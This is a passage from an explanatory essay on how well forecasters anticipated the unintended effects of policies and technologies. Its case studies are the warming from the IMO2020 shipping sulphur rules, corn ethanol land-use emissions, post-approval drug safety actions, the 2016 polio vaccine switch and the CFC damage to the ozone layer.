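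Climate scientists express such effects as radiative forcing, the extra energy the Earth takes in, measured in watts per square metre. Sofiev and colleagues forecast 0.071 watts per square metre, or about 4 percent of the forcing from all human activity. Other researchers had estimated about 0.3 in 2009 and 0.33 in 2013 for a similar cut in sulphur. Scientists had therefore predicted the direction of the effect at least a decade before the rule, but their estimates of its size differed more than fourfold. The warming was anticipated though unintended, which makes it a "permitted outcome" in de Zwart's terminology.

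After 2020, estimates of the shipping regulations' effect on the climate seemed to converge. In a May 2026 preprint, *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, Smith, Henry and colleagues put the range in recent climate models at 0.07 to 0.15. They argue that the models agree mainly because they share an assumption.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that can be over 100 kilometres wide. It can't follow the exhaust of a single ship, so modellers have to choose how large the sulphate particles are when they enter the box. Most still use a size chosen in the early 2000s, which is much larger than aircraft have measured in ship exhaust. A particle of half the diameter has an eighth of the mass, so the same amount of sulphur makes eight times as many particles. Plymouth Marine Laboratory (2024) had already quoted a researcher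 who thought one of the estimates might be too low, partly because models didn't yet represent ships' particles accurately.

Smith and colleagues changed the assumption in a British model called UKESM1.1. With the usual particles it gave a forcing of 0.10. With smaller ones it gave 0.19 to 0.31, depending on the exact size. When they also assumed that 10 percent of the sulphur left the ship as sulphate, instead of the usual 2.5 percent, it gave 0.41. They then compared the model with estimates that other researchers had made from satellite data for three cloudy stretches of ocean:

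| Region | Satellite-based estimate | Model, usual assumptions | Model, small particles and 10 percent sulphate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Pacific | 2.29 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Southeast Pacific | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Southeast Atlantic | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

*Change in the effect of clouds, in watts per square metre.*

The usual assumptions give estimates that are a fraction of the satellite figures everywhere, and even the highest setting gives only about half the satellite figures. But satellite data can't separate cloud changes caused by ship fuel from those caused by ocean warming, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed.

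The journal has published the referees' reports on *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (2026). Two anonymous referees thought the conclusions were overstated, one because the paper relies on a single model. The third, Robert Wood of the University of Washington, would have published the paper almost unchanged, but he raised equally serious questions. Ship plumes spread at about 2 kilometres an hour, so after two days they barely fill one of the model's boxes, but the model mixes the exhaust through the whole box at once. Earlier measurements in a shipping lane had also found that exhaust reduced the water in clouds, while in the model it increases it. Smith and colleagues replied in September 2026, and the paper is still under review. They have good evidence that the range of 0.07 to 0.15 is too narrow, but much less evidence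 that the true figure is two to four times higher.

It is even harder to establish how much the rule has warmed the planet. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions are within internal variability*, ran 18 pairs of simulations that differed only in ships' emissions. The average warming for 2020 to 2040 was 0.03°C, with a range from −0.09 to 0.19°C, because natural swings in the weather and the oceans were larger than the effect. They showed that using only 10 pairs could have produced 0.05°C of warming or cooling by chance. Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 regulations accelerate global warming by up to 3 years in UKESM1*, reached a more worrying result with another model. Both studies used the usual particles, so their estimates would be too low if Smith and colleagues are right.

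Frank and Sudarshan could compare Indian districts with one another, but researchers cannot observe an atmosphere in which ships kept using the old fuel. They have to simulate it, so any error in the simulation becomes an error in the measured effect. For part of the effect, they have a real comparison group. A 2023 analysis of satellite data compared a busy shipping lane in the southeast Atlantic with the cleaner air on either side and found a forcing of about 2 watts per square metre from September to November. However, the analysis covers only one lane, and some exhaust drifts into the air outside it.

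Slow effects cause a similar problem even when they are local. Over thirty years, people move between districts, pollution spreads, and governments introduce other policies in only some places. It therefore becomes harder over time to believe that affected and unaffected districts would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The vulture study is credible partly because the birds vanished so quickly.

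### The American corn ethanol mandate

In 2005 the US Congress required fuel companies to blend biofuel into petrol, and in 2007 it greatly expanded the requirement. Most of the biofuel has been ethanol made from corn. The law requires ethanol's greenhouse gas emissions to be at least 20 percent lower than petrol's over its life cycle, from the field to the exhaust pipe. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast that by 2022 corn ethanol would narrowly meet this requirement, with emissions 21.4 percent lower than petrol's.

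Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, concluded that ethanol was probably at least 24 percent worse than petrol instead. If so, the mandate had a perverse result. They reached this figure in several steps:

1. They estimated that the 2007 expansion created demand for an extra 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and raised the price of corn by about 30 percent.
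2. From farmers' past responses to prices, they estimated that this added 2.1 million hectares of cropland between 2008 and 2016. Some of it came from ploughing up grassland, and some was land that farmers would otherwise have stopped farming.
3. They estimated that the change in land use released 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or kept it from returning to the soil. Spread over 30 years of extra ethanol, this is 29.7 grams per megajoule of fuel energy.
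4. They added 9 grams for nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that comes from fertiliser, for a total of 38.7.

The EPA had forecast −3.8 grams for land use within the United States, meaning a small saving. Replacing that with 38.7 raises ethanol's total from 73.2 to 115.7 grams, against 93.1 for petrol. Lark and colleagues made the same substitution in two other official calculations, with milder results:

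| Calculation | Original result against petrol | With the new land-use figure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 21.4 percent lower | 24.3 percent higher |
| California Air Resources Board | 23.7 percent lower | 12.5 percent higher |
| Argonne National Laboratory | 42.4 percent lower | 3.0 percent lower |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows comes from different estimates of the emissions from clearing farmland abroad. The EPA estimated that American ethanol would lead farmers in other countries to clear land, adding about 30 grams of emissions per megajoule. The estimate from Argonne's model is about 5 grams.

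This study has no comparison group either, because corn sells in a national market and the mandate raised prices for every farmer. Lark and colleagues had to model what prices would have been under the 2005 law alone. Their 95 percent range for the rise in the price of corn is 5 to 70 percent, but they didn't carry this uncertainty through to the later steps. Their range for new cropland, 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares, is therefore far too narrow.

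Critics replied within weeks. Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), a group that included researchers from Argonne and Purdue University, argued in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* that the study overestimated ethanol's emissions. In December the US Department of Agriculture reached a similar view in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), which concentrates on the soil. Much of the new cropland came out of the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep land under grass for 10 to 15 years. The review argues that such land can't lose more carbon than it gained while under grass. The study's figures imply a loss of 72.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, so the land would have had to gain 4.85 tonnes per acre a year for 15 years. The department's own model estimates a gain of about 0.4 tonnes per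 acre a year.

This is the most damaging objection, but it applies only to land that farmers had ploughed before. Old pasture can hold far more carbon, and the two sides disagree about how much of the new cropland was long-established grass. The department also concedes that some reserve land had been under grass for more than 15 years, and that other scientists think its type of model underestimates the gain. Soil samples from converted fields would help more than further modelling.

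Taheripour and colleagues also objected that the study counted some nitrous oxide twice, and that the mandate was not the only reason for the growth in ethanol. In *Lark Response to Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US RFS” Study*, the original researchers called the criticisms unsupported and blamed misunderstandings of their methods. The critics then published a second response, which the ethanol trade group Growth Energy presented in *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022). It emphasises an admission by Lark and colleagues that their results describe ethanol demand in general, whatever caused it, though the original paper had said much the same. This weakens the study's claim about the effects of the mandate but not its claim about the effects of ethanol. By December, Lark and colleagues were answering another group of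 critics in the journal that had published the study, with *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022).

Both sides have interests in the dispute. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, paid for part of the original study, and the Department of Agriculture exists partly to support farmers.

By a rough calculation, if the carbon figure is ten times too high, as the department suggests, and all the nitrous oxide is double counting, ethanol would come to about 80 grams in the EPA's analysis. That is 14 percent better than petrol but short of the 20 percent the law requires. With Argonne's lower figure for land abroad, ethanol would pass easily. The claim that ethanol is worse than petrol therefore depends on the disputed soil carbon, but whether it misses the legal target depends more on what happened to land in other countries.

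Researchers predicted the land-use effect. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that growing fuel on American cropland would increase greenhouse gases, because farmers would clear land to replace the lost food. The Counter, an American food news site, notes that people have raised such concerns since the mandate began. The EPA took them seriously enough to include land use in its 2010 forecast, but expected nearly all the damage to be abroad. Forecasters did better on water pollution. Lark and colleagues estimate that the mandate increased nitrate leaching from farmland by 5.3 percent and soil erosion by 4.7 percent, both within the range that researchers had projected at the start.

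The *Science* warning came about two months after Congress expanded the mandate. The law allowed periodic reviews and lower targets if ethanol caused severe environmental harm, but the government had not used this power to revise the targets when Lark and colleagues wrote. They doubt that lower targets would now achieve much, because companies have already built the distilleries and ethanol has a market of its own, a situation Collingridge would have called entrenchment.

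### New drugs after approval

Like the case histories, these three cases can't show how often new technologies cause unexpected harm. For drugs, researchers can calculate this rate because regulators keep a list of every product they approve.

In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study of all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017 and counted three kinds of safety action: withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and public safety alerts. According to Fricker's report on the study for the cancer news site ecancer, they found 123 actions, only three of them withdrawals. Ten years after approval, 30.8 percent of the drugs had been subject to at least one action, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

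These drugs had all passed clinical trials, which have the best comparison group because researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative. But according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18 percent chance of including at least one case. Once 100,000 people take the drug, doctors can expect about 20 cases. A six-month trial of any size also can't detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

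The rate of safety actions depends heavily on what counts as one. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers American drugs for rare diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. *How safe are new drugs?* covers drugs in Canada and counts only withdrawals.

| Drugs followed | What counts | Share affected | Time to first action |
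|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US drugs, 2001–2010 (Fricker) | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety alert | 30.8 percent within 10 years | Median 4.2 years |
| US drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 (*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*) | Any safety change to the label | 69.2 percent | Not given |
| The same drugs | Boxed warning or suspension | 14.5 percent | Mean 4.0 years |
| 52 US cancer drugs with early approval, 2011–2020 (*Postmarket Safety Actions*) | Any new warning, safety alert or withdrawal | 69.2 percent | Median 2.2 years |
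| 528 new drugs in Canada, 1990–2009 (*How safe are new drugs?*) | Withdrawal | 4.2 percent | Not given |

A regulator can therefore reasonably forecast that a new drug has about a 30 percent chance of a notable safety action within ten years and a much smaller chance of withdrawal. Nobody can predict from these figures which drugs will be affected or what the harm will be, but a regulator can use them to decide how much to spend on monitoring after approval and when to expect results.

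Not every safety action follows an unexpected harm. Of the 31 drugs for rare diseases with a serious action, 23 already had a boxed warning that the FDA then strengthened. A drug with a newly discovered risk may also still do far more good than harm, so a safety action doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. However, the count leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet, so the true share is probably higher.

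*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers only drugs that were withdrawn somewhere in the world, so it can't show how often drugs are withdrawn. The median time from launch to the first report of harm was 8 years for all the drugs and 4 years for those launched after 1960. Some of that difference may be real improvement, but a recent drug can appear in the list only if its harm was found quickly. Recent drugs with slower harms are still on sale and haven't been counted, which makes the median delay for recent drugs look shorter.

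Regulators look only for harms to patients, so even a complete list of drugs would leave out other harms. Diclofenac's effect on vultures, for example, would not have appeared in any of these figures.

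## The 2016 polio vaccine switch: a risk forecast and not contained

As with ship fuel and corn ethanol, researchers published numerical forecasts before most of the world changed its polio vaccine in 2016. They expected outbreaks and specified what health authorities would have to do to stop them. We can therefore compare the forecasts with both the response and the outcome.

### How an oral vaccine can cause polio

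Polio is a virus that spreads mainly through faeces and paralyses a small share of the people it infects. It has three types, and a vaccine has to protect against each. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus and costs poor countries about 12 US cents a dose. It protects the gut, so vaccinated children are less likely to pass polio on. They also shed the weakened virus, which can immunise people around them.

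The weakened virus in the oral vaccine mutates as it multiplies. Very rarely, it paralyses a vaccinated child or a close contact. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) puts the number of such cases at 200 to 400 a year before the switch. Where few children are immune, the virus can also pass from child to child for many months, mutating until it spreads and paralyses like wild polio.

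Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − immune share)

R₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. If R₀ is 5, the virus dies out once more than 80 percent of people are effectively immune, and if R₀ is 10, it takes more than 90 percent (Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson, 2016, *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*).

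Nobody had detected wild type 2 polio since 1999, so the oral vaccine had become the main source of type 2 polio. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the oral vaccine against all three types with one against only types 1 and 3. They all switched within two weeks because a country still using the old vaccine could have spread type 2 virus to neighbours whose immunity to it was falling.

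Immunity fell because children born after the switch neither received live type 2 vaccine nor caught the weakened virus from others, and because older children's gut protection faded. Countries were supposed to add at least one injection of inactivated (killed-virus) vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does much less to stop infection of the gut. In Israel, where over 90 percent of children had received the injections, wild type 1 polio circulated for about a year from 2013 without paralysing anyone.

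Health workers therefore still needed live type 2 vaccine to stop outbreaks, and each use could start another. A campaign that reaches nearly every child ends the outbreak and leaves the vaccine virus few people to infect, but one that misses many children may fail to end the outbreak and also let the vaccine virus spread.

### The forecast and its conditions

The forecast came from Kid Risk, a research organisation in Florida, and scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2012 Kid Risk had listed the conditions for a safe withdrawal. Countries needed high immunity to type 2 and no ongoing type 2 outbreaks, and the world needed a vaccine stockpile, emergency plans and good surveillance.

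Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015), in *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052*, then simulated the withdrawal of all three types. They divided the world into 710 populations of about 10 million people and included random events such as laboratory leaks. Under the main plan, 96 of the 100 runs had at least one outbreak that needed a response. Outbreaks stayed under control in 98 runs, with an average of 340 people paralysed after the withdrawals. The other two runs passed 50,000 cases, the point at which the researchers assumed countries would go back to the oral vaccine.

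*Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Badizadegan, Wassilak and colleagues, 2024) reports 57 such failures in a larger set of 1,000 runs. The modellers' estimate of a 94 percent chance of success comes from these runs. "Success" meant staying below 50,000 cases of all types by 2052, so a run with 40,000 paralysed children would have counted as a success.

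The estimate also assumed a strong response to every outbreak. Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterization of outbreak response strategies and potential vaccine stockpile needs*, showed how much this mattered. If each round of vaccination reaches a share c of children, and a share p of those it misses are missed again next time, then:

share never reached after n rounds = (1 − c) × pⁿ⁻¹

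One example was a type 1 outbreak in a place where R₀ is 13, so about 92 percent of people must be immune to stop transmission. When each round reached 50 percent of children and p, the chance that a child missed in one round is missed again in the next, was 80 percent, even seven rounds failed to end the outbreak. By the formula, those rounds would leave 13 percent of children without a single dose. With 80 percent coverage and p at 70 percent, six rounds would leave about 3 percent without a dose, and the outbreak ended after two series of six rounds. With 95 percent coverage, series of four rounds were enough.

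The number of failed runs also rose, from 2 to 6 in 100, when the first round always came 60 days after detection instead of 30. The modellers put the chance of running short of ready-to-use vaccine at over 25 percent.

They had therefore warned that a slow or weak response could fail, though such conditions are harder to remember than the figure of 94 percent. *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame* explains that they had assumed the authorities would follow all their recommendations, and that they meant their figures to show how risk depended on what the authorities did.

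### What the authorities did

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and the CDC, went ahead with the switch before several conditions were met. Molodecky and Sutter found that it had 519 million doses in the type 2 stockpile instead of the 750 million first planned, and only about half the inactivated vaccine it needed. Type 2 virus was already spreading unnoticed in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had gone nearly a year without a type 2 vaccination campaign, then held two in quick succession just before the switch. Those campaigns probably started the outbreaks that appeared there a year later.

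Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, compared Kid Risk's advice on outbreaks with later practice.

| | Recommended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4, or 6 where polio spreads most easily | 2, plus 2 more if the virus kept spreading |
| Children reached per round | 80 percent | 15 to 80 percent, depending on the place |
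| Missed children missed again | 70 percent | 70 to 95 percent |
| Area, where polio spreads easily | The whole region, about 100 million people | The affected population and its four worst-performing neighbours |
| Ages | Under five, or everyone born since the switch if that was more | Under five |

By the formula above, the recommended four rounds would leave about 7 percent of children unreached, while two rounds at the worst performance level would leave 81 percent unreached.

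The programme's first guidelines called for at least five vaccination rounds, close to the advice. In mid-2017 it halved both the number of rounds and the target population. Research supported fewer rounds, but the programme reduced the area mainly to save vaccine. Cases rose from 84 in the third year after the switch to 544 in the fourth, while the number of doses stayed at about 110 million. In the fourth year, 42 percent of virus detections came from outside the areas that recent campaigns had covered. For 44 percent of detections, the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters learned of the virus.

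The programme could not quickly buy more type 2 vaccine because manufacturers had stopped making it in bulk. Strict rules on handling the virus, meant to keep it from escaping, had encouraged them to stop. The same rules made the switch hard to reverse, so the planners had created a lock-in. Some countries then delayed campaigns to wait for a new oral vaccine that is less likely to mutate back into a harmful form. It arrived in 2021 and has helped less than many people hoped. By May 2024 it had started at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases.

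A strong response was possible in some difficult places. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their first outbreaks after the switch by running large, repeated campaigns that closely followed the original guidelines.

### The outcome

The switch was meant to end outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 polio. But by spring 2024, the virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and the programme had spent over $1.8 billion on outbreaks. From January 2010 to April 2016, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. Molodecky and Sutter describe the rise as tenfold and call the switch "a failure". The period after the switch was longer, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

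The net harm is smaller than those figures, because some cases would have occurred without the switch. The old vaccine would have gone on paralysing some recipients and their contacts, and the switch ended the cases caused by its type 2 strain. Without the switch, outbreaks might also have grown and cases risen above 50 a year, because the programme was expected to hold fewer preventive campaigns.

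Early reports had been much more favourable. Evaluations soon after the switch praised the withdrawal, which had been a remarkable feat of organisation. In *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) found that about six months after the switch, events had mostly matched the model. But they called the virus in Nigeria and Pakistan a serious risk, and calculated that the chance of having to bring back the oral vaccine would exceed 60 percent if health workers used it against outbreaks for only a year or less. In 2018 Isobel Blake and colleagues, including Molodecky and Sutter, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that high immunity had confined type 2 outbreaks to areas already known to be at high risk.

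These reports weren't careless, since only four countries had detected the virus two years after the switch. But the programme had never defined failure or planned a formal review, so nothing required it to change course when cases multiplied. Molodecky and Sutter completed their evaluation eight years after the switch.

The forecasts were better at predicting outbreaks than at predicting their control. The planners who sized the stockpile expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. The number of outbreaks that came from the old vaccine was close to this forecast. But the planners did not expect the response to let those outbreaks grow and start new ones. Runs of the 2015 simulation usually ended in either quick control or an explosion of cases. Instead, the virus kept circulating in several countries and has paralysed hundreds of children in most years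 since 2019.

### The modellers' look-back

In their 2023 study, Thompson and colleagues restarted their model from the end of 2016, using countries' actual immunity at that time. They estimated the chance that type 2 would die out by the end of 2026.

| Vaccine used against outbreaks | Response as carried out | Response as recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Existing type 2 oral vaccine | 34 percent | 89 percent |
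| New vaccine that sometimes mutates back | 33 percent | 93 percent |
| Ideal vaccine that never mutates back | 64 percent | 100 percent |

*All figures assume that every country also gives inactivated vaccine.*

In the model, a better response to outbreaks would have helped more than a perfect vaccine. It would also have used fewer doses of the existing vaccine, an average of 284 million instead of 576 million, because outbreaks would have ended sooner. The vaccine shortage was therefore partly a result of the weak response as well as a cause of it.

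The 89 percent measures whether type 2 dies out by 2026, while the earlier 94 percent measures whether all types stay below 50,000 cases until 2052, so one is not a direct check on the other. The 89 percent also warrants caution because the modellers were judging their own advice with their own model, and they had an interest in finding that it would have worked. The recommended response assumes 80 percent coverage everywhere, including in war zones. The model of actual practice is too favourable in one respect, since it still starts the first round within 45 days.

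The model also overestimated cases. Given the response that was actually carried out, it projects an average of about 14,000 cases by the end of 2026, although individual runs range from about 1,000 to 48,000. By spring 2024 the real count was well below that average, and yearly cases had fallen from a peak of over 1,000 to 601 two years later. The modellers attribute part of the difference to luck, because in some runs the virus reached India or Bangladesh, where it could spread very fast.

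Surveillance records better support the modellers' main conclusion. From these records, Molodecky and Sutter also concluded that the main cause was the failure to stop outbreaks. But they wanted health workers to use inactivated vaccine in outbreaks as well, although Kid Risk had found it ineffective for that purpose. Egypt's experience fits both views, because the inactivated vaccine protected children there but did not stop the virus. Over 95 percent of Egypt's children receive routine vaccines, and type 2 virus circulated for about two years without paralysing any children.

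### Forecasting the response as well

The 94 percent was a conditional forecast, so to decide whether to start, the authorities also needed to know how likely they were to meet its conditions. If q is the chance of a response as good as the modellers recommended, and the alternative is a response like the real one, the look-back figures give:

chance that type 2 dies out = q × 89 percent + (1 − q) × 34 percent

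If q, the probability of responding as recommended, is 50 percent, the chance of success is about 62 percent. For an 80 percent chance of success, the planners would have had to be about 84 percent sure of responding as recommended. This is only a rough guide, because real performance is a matter of degree, but it shows that a headline figure can leave out how much success depends on the response.

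Evidence available in 2016 suggested that q was low. In May of that year, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a population resembling northern Pakistan and Afghanistan. They assumed that ordinary campaigns in its least vaccinated part reached only 35 percent of children, and that 95 percent of those missed were missed again. Yet the global forecast assumed that emergency campaigns would reach 80 percent everywhere. Emergency campaigns may well do better than ordinary ones, but the assumption that they would more than double their reach in the hardest places needed an explanation.

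The forecast also tested the safeguards mostly one at a time. In the 2015 study, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modeled what would happen if countries failed to raise immunity before the switch. Every run produced a type 2 outbreak, but strong campaigns always controlled it, and the number of failed runs rose only from two to three. In reality, one problem could defeat several safeguards at once. The Nigerian government did not control parts of Borno state, so health workers there could not vaccinate children, detect the virus or respond rapidly.

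This required no new science. People who had run campaigns in Borno or eastern Congo could have estimated how many children the next campaign would reach, and the modellers could have used those estimates to forecast the switch as the authorities were likely to carry it out. The authorities might still have gone ahead, but later or with a larger stockpile.

### Plans for types 1 and 3

The programme still intends to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3. An outbreak could do more harm this time, because type 1 paralyses about 1 in 200 of the people it infects who have no immunity, compared with 1 in 2,000 for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter would first require the eradication of wild polio and proof, rather than a promise, that the programme can end persistent outbreaks within six months. They also want manufacturers to keep making the vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal,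 so that countries can start using it again if they need to.

They make three further proposals about how to plan:

- **A formal role for critics.** The programme would commission a "plan B" from critical voices. Its technical advisers had met several times a year before the switch without spotting the main weaknesses. Critics would help most if they had access to data on past campaigns and if the programme had to answer them.
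- **Failure criteria set in advance.** The programme would define success and failure beforehand, check progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years. The choice of criteria matters more than the date. A count of affected countries would have made the 2016 switch look like a success after two years, whereas a six-month limit on outbreaks would have shown that Nigeria and the Congo were in trouble.
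- **Withdrawal by region.** Europe, the Americas and the western Pacific would stop first, then South-East Asia, and finally Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. This would give the programme experience where mistakes do least harm, but it gives up the protection of stopping together. In the 2016 modelling, gaps of more than six months between neighbours could become dangerous, so the first regions would need high coverage with inactivated vaccine.

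The preparations have so far repeated some of the earlier problems. The programme's strategy allowed withdrawal as early as 2027 and called for extra vaccination campaigns over several years beforehand. In September 2024, Badizadegan and colleagues reported that these campaigns had not happened. The programme had moved money from preventive campaigns to responding to type 2 outbreaks, and from 2021 to 2023 vaccine-derived type 1 poliovirus caused more cases than wild type 1. Molodecky and Sutter thought that meeting their conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort from 2024, which would rule out 2027. The programme has since extended its strategy to 2029.

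## Ozone depletion: a harm forecast and largely corrected

The polio programme had not decided in advance what would count as failure or when to review its plan. Governments took more care with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Their treaty required regular reviews, which mattered because the forecasts behind it were badly wrong about where ozone would disappear and how fast. But scientists had correctly warned in 1974 that CFCs threatened ozone, eleven years before anyone reported a large loss.

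### A safer refrigerant

Home refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 a General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley, who had discovered that lead stops engine knock, began looking for a replacement. The team chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did not burn and were barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Andrews credits CFCs with making it safe to refrigerate food and medicine on a large scale. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

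CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The British chemist James Lovelock found one of them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and saw no conceivable hazard, since the amounts were far too small to poison anyone.

### The chlorine reactions

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gases ended up. They concluded that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

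Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, a free oxygen atom bonds with the removed one, which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. They calculated that if production stayed at its 1972 level, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times what they were then. With this bathtub model of accumulation, they could give a warning without any evidence of damage, using only the rate of production, the lifetime of the gases and some laboratory chemistry.

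Nobody could have made this forecast in 1930. Chemists did not work out how small amounts of a catalyst could destroy ozone until around 1970, when they were studying nitrogen oxides and the exhaust of planned supersonic airliners. By then, CFCs had been on sale for about 40 years.

### Forecasts that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant.

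| Year of report | Predicted eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 |
| 1979 | About 16 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the reactions. In 1977 they found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was much faster than the models had assumed. More chlorine would therefore escape from its stable compounds, which raised the predicted ozone loss. Later measurements of other reactions lowered the prediction again. Modellers also began to include rising levels of carbon dioxide and methane, which offset part of the loss.

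The range in the 1976 report proved more reliable than any of the central estimates, since every later figure in the table falls inside it. But companies and officials reacted mostly to the central estimates. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the pressure to do more eased as the predicted losses shrank, and around 1980 the largest producer, DuPont, wound down its research on substitutes.

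### Why the models missed the Antarctic hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The models had predicted a loss of a few percent over many decades, most of it much higher in the stratosphere. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

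The models included only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, as the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties for the UN, explains, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air, and clouds form in it. The two stable compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

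HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that destroy ozone. The models also lacked a second cycle, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) combine. This cycle lets the destruction continue without free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in weak polar light.

Susan Solomon and others proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the hole from Chile and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020), Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara describe the threat as "far worse than forecast".

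The models lacked the important reaction, so measuring the others more precisely would not have helped. Even the wide range forecast in 1976 allowed only for errors in the chemistry that scientists knew to include. Scientists found the ozone hole because British researchers had measured ozone at Halley Bay every year since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

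Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole. The negotiators relied on the global forecasts and agreed to halve CFC production and use in rich countries by 1999. That was far too little to stop such long-lasting gases from building up.

The treaty survived this mistake because countries had to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels, of which there are now three. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the consequences for health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, many of whose members have come from industry, judges where alternatives could replace the controlled chemicals and at what cost.

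Countries can tighten the controls on any chemical already in the treaty without negotiating a new one. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most rich countries and most developing ones. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

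The treaty gave developing countries more time to comply and help with the cost. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for its Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

### The world without the treaty

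*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* compares two simulations. One follows the real decline in ozone-depleting chemicals and closely matches observed ozone. The other assumes that their production grew by 3 percent a year after 1987. In that simulation, the Antarctic hole is 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole opens over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Even in the tropics, where ozone has changed little, the treaty prevented a loss of about 5 percent. An earlier simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues used the same growth rate and projected a loss of 67 percent of the world's ozone by 2065.

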